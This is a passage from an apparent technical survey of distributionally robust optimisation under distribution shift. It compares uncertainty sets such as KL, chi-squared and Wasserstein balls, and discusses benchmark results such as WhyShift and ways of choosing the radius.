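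The noise test supports the capacity argument less than BiasedSST does. With fewer than 20% of the census labels flipped, the linear adversary performed almost the same as a loss-based method set up to protect any 20% of the data. The loss-based method fell far behind only when more than 20% of the labels were flipped.

A very simple adversary can also fail to upweight all the groups that matter. In BiasedSST, suppose the adversary's score adds a for the prefix and b for a positive label. The two rare groups then score a + b and 0, and the two common groups score a and b. Both pairs have the same total, so the adversary cannot rank both rare groups above both common ones. Using a separate linear function for each label removes this restriction.

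*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) formalises the capacity limit as an uncertainty set. Let π be a probability distribution over weighting functions, chosen before seeing the data. The adversary may choose another distribution δ over these functions with KL(δ||π) ≤ γ, and it weights each example by the functions' average value under δ. For linear functions and a Gaussian π centred on zero, this amounts to a limit on the length of the parameter vector. Picking out arbitrary mislabelled examples requires a long description and hence a large γ. A smaller γ also tightens the paper's bound on the error in estimating the worst case. The bound is of order √((γ + C)/n), where C measures the complexity of the classifier.

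In practice, the adversary takes the classifier's last-layer features as input and is either a penalised linear layer for each label or a small network with a noisy hidden layer. With two classes, the classifier's prediction is a linear function of these features, so a linear layer for each label can rank examples exactly by loss. Any effective restriction on the linear adversary must therefore come from the penalty on its parameters. The experiments are consistent with this. Loosening the constraint gave results similar to CVaR, and tightening it improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. The constrained method also did better than CVaR with random label noise on both datasets.

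The next table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, some of them toxic, grouped by the identities they mention. JTT ("just train twice") trains one classifier, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
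| Balancing the classes | 85.8 | 80.4 | 67.7 |
| JTT | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Bitrate-constrained, linear | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

The constrained adversary clearly beats CVaR, but balancing the classes does nearly as well without an adversary. Learned weights may partly be an indirect way of balancing classes. Lahoti and colleagues saw this on the census data, where the adversary gave high weights to the rarer class even when the classifier made no errors on it. The RP-DRO experiments did not include a class-balancing baseline, so they cannot exclude the same explanation.

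The table's results on the image datasets also depend on group labels in the validation set. When *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, the linear version fell to 68.9% on Waterbirds and 55.8% on CelebA. RP-DRO had similar results without group labels, at 73.5% and 55.8%. CVaR dropped to 63.9% and 33.6%, so the constrained adversary still did better, but having group labels for validation made more difference than the choice between these two adversaries.

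### Restricting the weights by other knowledge

A modeller who knows something about the direction of the shift can restrict the weights without a network. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2024) requires the ratio r to follow a chosen order, such as one in which a patient's weight never falls with age. Suppose five age bands are equally common and have losses of 0.2, 1.0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, from youngest to oldest. An adversary free to put all the weight on one band reaches a loss of 1.0. If the weights may not fall with age, it can put weight on the second band only by giving every older band at least as much, and the worst case is 0.6. This bound holds only for populations that shift in the assumed direction.

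*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each training example a score from an optimal-transport problem, with lower scores for examples that fit a reference distribution better. The method then minimises the average score plus τ times a KL penalty, which makes each weight proportional to the example's base weight times exp(−score/τ). This is an exponential tilt based on the score instead of the loss, so a high loss alone does not increase an example's weight. Unlike RP-DRO, which needs only the training data, the method needs a reference distribution that resembles the intended test population.

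## How well the sets cover real shifts

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 independent Gaussian features, and the mean of each one moves by 0.1 standard deviations between training and deployment. The change would be hard to see in a plot of any single feature. Moving a Gaussian's mean by δ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of δ²/2, and divergences add across independent features, so the total is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. By the log(1/α) rule, a KL ball of radius 5 also contains every subset that holds at least 0.7% of the data, so with 10,000 examples the adversary could discard all but 68.

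The same ball lets the adversary move one feature by 3.2 standard deviations and leave the other 999 alone. If the loss is linear in that feature, the real shift changes the expected loss by 0.1 standard deviations, while the worst-case shift changes it by 3.2.

Other sets have similar problems. The chi-squared divergence of this shift is about 11,000, more than twice the largest value that any reweighting of 10,000 examples can reach, so a ball large enough to contain the shift would also contain every reweighting of the sample. No CVaR set contains the shift, because the shift's likelihood ratio has no upper limit. The type-2 Wasserstein distance is 3.2 under the Euclidean metric, and a ball of that radius again allows a move of 3.2 in a single feature. The distance is only 0.1 under the maximum metric, which measures the largest change in any feature. A ball of that radius fits this shift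 much better, but only someone who expects small changes in every feature would choose it.

The ball only needs to cover the shift in the features that affect the loss, not the whole test distribution. If the loss depends on only ten of the features, and the shift in those ten has a divergence of 0.05, a ball of radius 0.05 bounds the loss under the real shift. The smallest subpopulation in that ball has 95% of the data. The radius needed therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and a divergence measured over all features can greatly overstate it.

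### Splitting a drop in performance

A more useful measurement asks how much each kind of shift contributes to a model's loss. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method for this called DISDE. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. The relation between inputs and labels can be compared only for inputs that occur in both, so the method defines a shared input distribution s, with

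s(x) proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

A classifier learns to tell training inputs from test inputs. Its predicted probabilities supply the weights that turn either sample into an estimate for s. The change in expected loss then splits into three parts:

1. the change from p to s, with the training relation between inputs and labels;
2. the change from the training relation to the test relation, with inputs from s;
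3. the change from s to q, with the test relation.

Suppose half of the training inputs are young people and half middle-aged, while half of the test inputs are middle-aged and half old. The training losses are 0.1 for the young and 0.2 for the middle-aged, and the test losses are 0.3 for the middle-aged and 0.5 for the old, so the average loss rises from 0.15 to 0.40. Only the middle-aged occur in both datasets, so s consists of them, and the three parts of the increase are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10.

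Reweighting the training data can address the first part. The second part comes from conditional shift and may require new features or labels. The third comes from inputs that are rare or absent in training and may require collecting and labelling new examples.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, predicting whether a person has a job. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under and the test data came from the general population, the method attributed the drop to new inputs. When young people were merely over-represented in training, it correctly attributed a substantial part of the drop to the first term.

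### Which shifts occur in practice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to five datasets from the US census and traffic records. The shifts in their benchmark, WhyShift, are mostly differences between states or cities. The table shows the drop in accuracy for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and the share of that drop that comes from conditional shift. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy on the training population predicts its accuracy on the test population, measured by the R² of a straight line fitted across all methods and settings. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction.

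| Training and test populations | Prediction task | Drop (points) | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| California to South Dakota | Income | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Length of taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
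| California to Oregon | Severity of accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the age mix, because they found few natural shifts in which the main change was in the inputs. Among 169 pairs of populations with a performance drop of more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs. The paper's introduction gives 80% for the same pairs. Both percentages cover only shifts that harmed a model, so they do not show how common conditional shift is among all changes in tabular data.

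*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues) later reached the same conclusion with far more comparisons. It analysed 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets and found that conditional shift was more prevalent in those datasets, whereas covariate shift dominated in image data. The two studies share authors, so the second is not an independent replication.

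A plausible cause of the difference between tables and images is that an image usually contains what a person needs to label it, while a table can lack a variable that affects the outcome. If that variable's distribution differs between places, the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome differs too.

High accuracy on the training population carries over to the test population much more reliably when a change in the inputs causes the drop in accuracy. R² is at least 0.75 in the two rows of the table with little conditional shift and at most 0.51 in the other six, although it does not fall steadily as the share of conditional shift rises. Improving an ordinary model is therefore a reasonable response to many covariate shifts, but a less dependable one when the relationship between inputs and labels changes.

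Older benchmarks can also leave little room for robust training to help. Liu and colleagues used five datasets common in fairness research to compare a model trained on the largest demographic group with the best model for the smallest group. The first model's error on the smallest group was only slightly higher.

### What membership is worth

A KL ball over inputs and labels can contain a conditional shift. The divergence separates into two non-negative parts,

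KL(q||p) = KL(q(x)||p(x)) + E_q(x)[KL(q(y given x)||p(y given x))],

so any conditional shift fits in a large enough ball, provided that it gives no probability to labels that were impossible before.

The income model's error rate rose from 18.3% to 28.6% when it moved from California to Puerto Rico. A KL ball of radius 0.031 is enough to make the worst-case error rate 28.6%. The true distribution for Puerto Rico may lie much farther away, but this small ball still bounds the model's error correctly. The bound doesn't produce a better model, because worst-case and ordinary error rates rank classifiers in the same order, as Hu and colleagues proved.

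A graded loss can change the model, but the change may be of little use. Suppose that 80% of college graduates who speak English well earn more than $50,000, as do 40% of those who don't speak it well. In one state 90% of graduates speak English well, and in another 20% do. If the data don't record language, a graduate's probability of earning more than $50,000 is 76% in the first state and 48% in the second. A KL ball around the first state needs a radius of 0.18 to contain the second, but the robust model predicts 50% for every graduate at any radius of 0.16 or more.

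| Model trained on the first state | Log loss in the first state | Log loss in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| ERM without the language column | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| KL-robust training without the language column | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ERM with the language column | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The test distribution is inside the ball, so the guarantee holds, and the robust model does better than ERM in the second state. But it does so by learning nothing about who earns more. Adding the missing variable helps in both states because it makes the relation between inputs and income the same in each.

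Liu and colleagues tried this remedy on the real data. They used a shallow decision tree to look for the inputs where the relation had changed most between California and Puerto Rico. The tree picked out college-educated people in occupations such as management, business and education, which suggested that language might matter. Adding English proficiency from the original census records raised XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4% to 79.7% and barely changed its accuracy in California. The same feature gave no significant improvement in South Dakota, so the remedy depends on understanding the particular shift.

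In a simulation of collecting new labels in Puerto Rico, adding 250 examples from the region the decision tree had found improved accuracy more than adding 250 examples chosen at random.

### Robust methods and simpler ones

WhyShift compares 22 methods, testing 200 settings of each method on each pair of populations, with more than 86,000 trained configurations in all. The DRO methods are DRO with CVaR and chi-squared balls, with and without DORO's outlier filter, and Group DRO with groups defined by sex or hour of the day. None uses a KL or Wasserstein ball. Liu and colleagues chose settings using validation data from the training population.

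The main comparison uses all the shifts in the table above except South Dakota, seven in total. DRO methods were competitive on three (Hawaii, Bogotá and the constructed age shift) and underperformed on the other four. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive on six, but their accuracy fell by as much as that of the other methods. They probably did better on the test population because they had fitted the training population better.

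Data balancing with XGBoost also showed no clear improvement over XGBoost alone on the WhyShift tasks. Balancing gives each class or group equal influence by reweighting or discarding examples. Idrissi and co-authors had found in 2022 that simple balancing competes with more complicated methods in worst-group accuracy, and the previous section reported a similar result for learned weights on images and comments.

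The two findings are compatible. On the bird and celebrity photographs, the test data differ from the training data mainly in the shares of known groups, and a balanced dataset is one of the mixtures in Group DRO's uncertainty set, so both methods address the shift that occurs. Giving men and women equal weight in the California data does not reproduce the relation between education and income in Puerto Rico, so neither method can help much there.

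Earlier image and text benchmarks showed the same problem. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and co-authors published in 2021, collected ten datasets with shifts such as those between hospitals or wildlife cameras. Ordinary models lost accuracy outside their training conditions, and the robust methods then available did not close the gap. The scores are out of date because the models are several generations old, but the benchmark showed that success on constructed shifts need not carry over to natural ones.

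### Tuning, model class and the choice of set

The WhyShift comparison can be criticised for tuning the methods on validation data from the training population. Such data reward accuracy on that population, so they tend to favour a weak adversary, even though DRO is designed to perform well on other populations. When Liu and colleagues chose settings on data from Puerto Rico instead, the DRO methods improved markedly. The tree ensembles also improved substantially, so the result shows the value of test data rather than an advantage specific to DRO. Choosing settings by performance on the worst subgroup within the Californian data made no significant difference.

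Some of DRO's apparent weakness in WhyShift could also come from the type of model used. All the DRO methods used fully connected neural networks, while the balancing methods used XGBoost, which usually does better on tabular data. The 2025 software library of Liu and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it adds approximate versions of Wasserstein and f-divergence training for tree ensembles.

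In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk from about 2024, Namkoong reports a follow-up analysis of 10,000 DRO models that differ in model class, type of uncertainty set, radius and validation method. Model class had the largest effect on accuracy in a new state. The effect of the uncertainty set was inconsistent and changed with the outcome being predicted. DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, a measure that should suit a worst-case method.

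Namkoong also examined the worst-case distributions and found that the one from a KL-robust model trained on California did not match real states. When he trained tree ensembles on the KL worst case for the insurance task, their accuracy in the worst of the 50 states improved, so the KL worst case evidently reflected something relevant to that state. But their accuracy across the states as a whole dropped a lot.

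Namkoong concludes that modellers have chosen sets for mathematical convenience and should build them from evidence about shifts. One way to do this is to let the adversary change only certain variables. In the opening example, restricting it to the ten features that affect the loss reduces the necessary radius from 5 to 0.05. For the insurance task in Nebraska and Louisiana, the largest change was in the relation between income and coverage, so he tested sets that allow shifts in selected inputs and the label. Performance varied a lot with the variables selected. A restricted set can help, but choosing the variables becomes as important as choosing the radius.

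The case for DRO is better when a few known quantities describe the shift. Namkoong gives fairness across demographic groups as an example.

### Estimated groups in a pretrained model

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, combine a tabular foundation model with a set designed for changing group shares. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. It predicts labels by reading the labelled training rows as context and needs no further training. The paper shows that even a strong model of this kind can still perform poorly on small groups. In a simulation with four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training data, TabPFN-3 had a mean accuracy of about 66% across groups but only 31% on the worst group.

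In TabPFN, the probability of a class is the total attention weight on context rows with that label. In the simulation, the median test row from a large group had 97% of its attention weight on rows from its own group, compared with 23% for small groups. The prediction for a member of a small group therefore came mainly from the labels of other groups.

The method, DR-TFM, clusters the training rows within each class using the pretrained model's internal representation of each row. It then applies Group DRO, treating each cluster as a group. It trains only a small network that rescales the attention, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. After training, the median attention to a row's own group was 56% for small groups and 64% for large ones.

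Kim and colleagues report that their method had substantially higher average worst-group accuracy on five tabular benchmarks than the pretrained models and robust baselines achieved without true group labels. Its mean accuracy was competitive. The method also raised average worst-group accuracy on census incomes and with four other pretrained models. They also chose its settings without true group labels, whereas many earlier results had the advantage of using them for that choice.

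These experiments support robust training on top of a good model when the groups' shares of the population change, but they do not test changes in how the groups themselves behave. A second version of DR-TFM partly addresses such changes. It forms several subsets of the training rows, has the pretrained model predict labels from each subset, and lets the adversary mix these predictions. The adversary can also move every input by a limited distance. It can thus change the relation between inputs and labels, but only towards relations that the model infers from some part of the training data.

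### Choosing the radius without test data

A modeller can set the radius from the number of training examples alone. For the reverse-KL ball of Sutter and colleagues and 20,000 examples, a radius of about 0.00015 corresponds to a 5% probability that the true loss exceeds the computed worst case. For data with finitely many possible values, they also prove a bound that holds at every sample size, but it multiplies this probability by (n + 1) to the power of the number of values, where n is the number of examples. With 100 possible values, keeping the probability at 5% requires a radius of 0.05, more than 300 times as large. A table with nine columns can have millions of possible rows, which makes the finite-sample bound useless.

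Such radii guard only against sampling error and are far too small to cover the real shifts. By the 1.92/n rule from the first section, a KL ball with 20,000 examples has a radius of 0.0001. Matching the increase in error in Puerto Rico took a radius of 0.031, over 300 times as large.

A developer can use past shifts to choose the radius by training on older data, testing on newer data, and picking the radius that would have worked best. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports the view behind the TabReD benchmark that all tabular data are inherently temporal, so tests should split them by time. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) instead emphasises shifts between domains.

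Past shifts help in choosing a radius only if the next shift resembles them, so it matters whether the data are split by year or by state. In WhyShift, the shift in New York between 2010 and 2017 was mild and came mostly from the inputs, whereas shifts between states were larger and mostly conditional. A radius tuned on past years could easily be wrong for a new state.

The radius also depends on the features. With English proficiency in the data, the error rate rose only from 18.2% in California to 20.3% in Puerto Rico. A KL radius of 0.0014 would match this increase, which is 22 times smaller than the radius without that feature. A team that adds a feature or changes its model can't assume its old radius still applies.

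When there are several source populations, their differences can determine the set directly. Şen and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Han that encloses the sources in a Wasserstein ball with an estimated centre and radius. This is reasonable if the new population is about as similar to the sources as they are to one another.

A developer who has no usable past shifts can construct some. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* proposes splits and synthetic datasets that differ in properties such as joint entropy, class concentration and the mutual information between variables. The splits often gave more realistic tests than random ones. Where they failed to predict performance on the real target, synthetic data designed to resemble the target succeeded. To design such data, the developer must know or guess some properties of the target, and so is uncertain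 about those properties instead of the radius.

Labels from the new population are the most direct evidence, and Liu and colleagues conclude that even a small validation set from it helps a lot. But small sets are noisy. If a model is right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy on 250 examples has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Choosing the best of 200 settings on such a set overstates the chosen setting's accuracy, by about 7.5 points if the settings are equally good and their errors are independent. Real settings make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but measuring final performance still requires a separate test set.

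Worst-group accuracy is harder to estimate because it depends on the smallest groups. If a model has 80% accuracy on each of 16 groups, and the validation set has 56 examples of each, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 71% by chance alone. A few group labels are still enough to rule out very poor settings, as the P-DRO and RP-DRO experiments showed, but not to reliably separate settings that differ by two or three points.

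New labels can also go into training, and the Puerto Rico experiment shows that adding 250 well-chosen labels to the training data helps. A small number of new labels may help more in training than in tuning a radius.

Analysts can sometimes report results over a range of radii instead of choosing one. Namkoong describes testing a study's findings on worst-case subpopulations, using the effect of Medicaid enrolment on doctor visits as an example. The analyst lowers the minimum size of the subpopulation until the finding fails. If it already fails for some subpopulation with 80% of the participants, a modest change in the population could overturn it. The data can help show how much shift a finding can withstand, but readers must judge for themselves how much shift is likely.

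### The sets compared

Computation time still affects the choice of set for models that a solver can handle. On 10,000 examples, the 2025 library took 0.9 seconds with a total variation ball, 2.3 with a KL ball, 31 with a kernel (MMD) ball and 141 with an outlier-robust Wasserstein set. These times include the library's acceleration, without which the kernel ball took more than two hours. From 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the accelerated time rose about 12-fold for the KL ball and 41-fold for the kernel ball.

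The table covers the main sets. "New inputs" means inputs outside the support of the training data.

| Set | Shifts covered | Shifts missed | Cost of the inner maximisation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | Reweightings within the radius, including unnamed subpopulations and limited conditional shifts | New inputs; small changes in many features, unless the radius is large | Low: a search over one temperature, but mini-batches bias the weights | Most of the weight goes to mislabelled examples |
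| Chi-squared ball or CVaR | Subpopulations above a minimum share | New inputs; for CVaR, any likelihood ratio above 1/α | Low: a search over one threshold, with less batch bias for CVaR | Outliers keep much of the weight, and decisions may stay the same as under ERM |
| Moment set | Any distribution with a permitted mean and covariance | Larger changes in mean or covariance | A semidefinite program, impractical for large networks | The worst case is an implausible distribution on a few points |
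| Wasserstein ball | Small changes to inputs, including new inputs nearby | Large changes in group shares, unless the radius is large | A convex program for suitable losses; a local search for neural networks | Training reduces to a standard penalty, or the search misses the worst case |
| Total variation or kernel ball | Movement of a limited share of the data to any point | For total variation, small changes to every input | Low to moderate for linear models; otherwise a search over all possible points | A few extreme points determine the result |
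| Mixture of known groups | Any change in group shares | Changes within groups, including unrecorded subgroups | Very low: a comparison of group losses | A noisy or inherently hard group takes most of the weight |
| Weights from a neural network | Reweightings that the network can represent | New inputs; groups the network cannot distinguish | Moderate: a second network, with no certificate | Results depend on the learning rate and stopping rule |
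| Generative adversary | New inputs that the generator can produce | Shifts outside the generator's range | High: repeated generation and training, with no certificate | The generator produces unrealistic data or misses the worst case |
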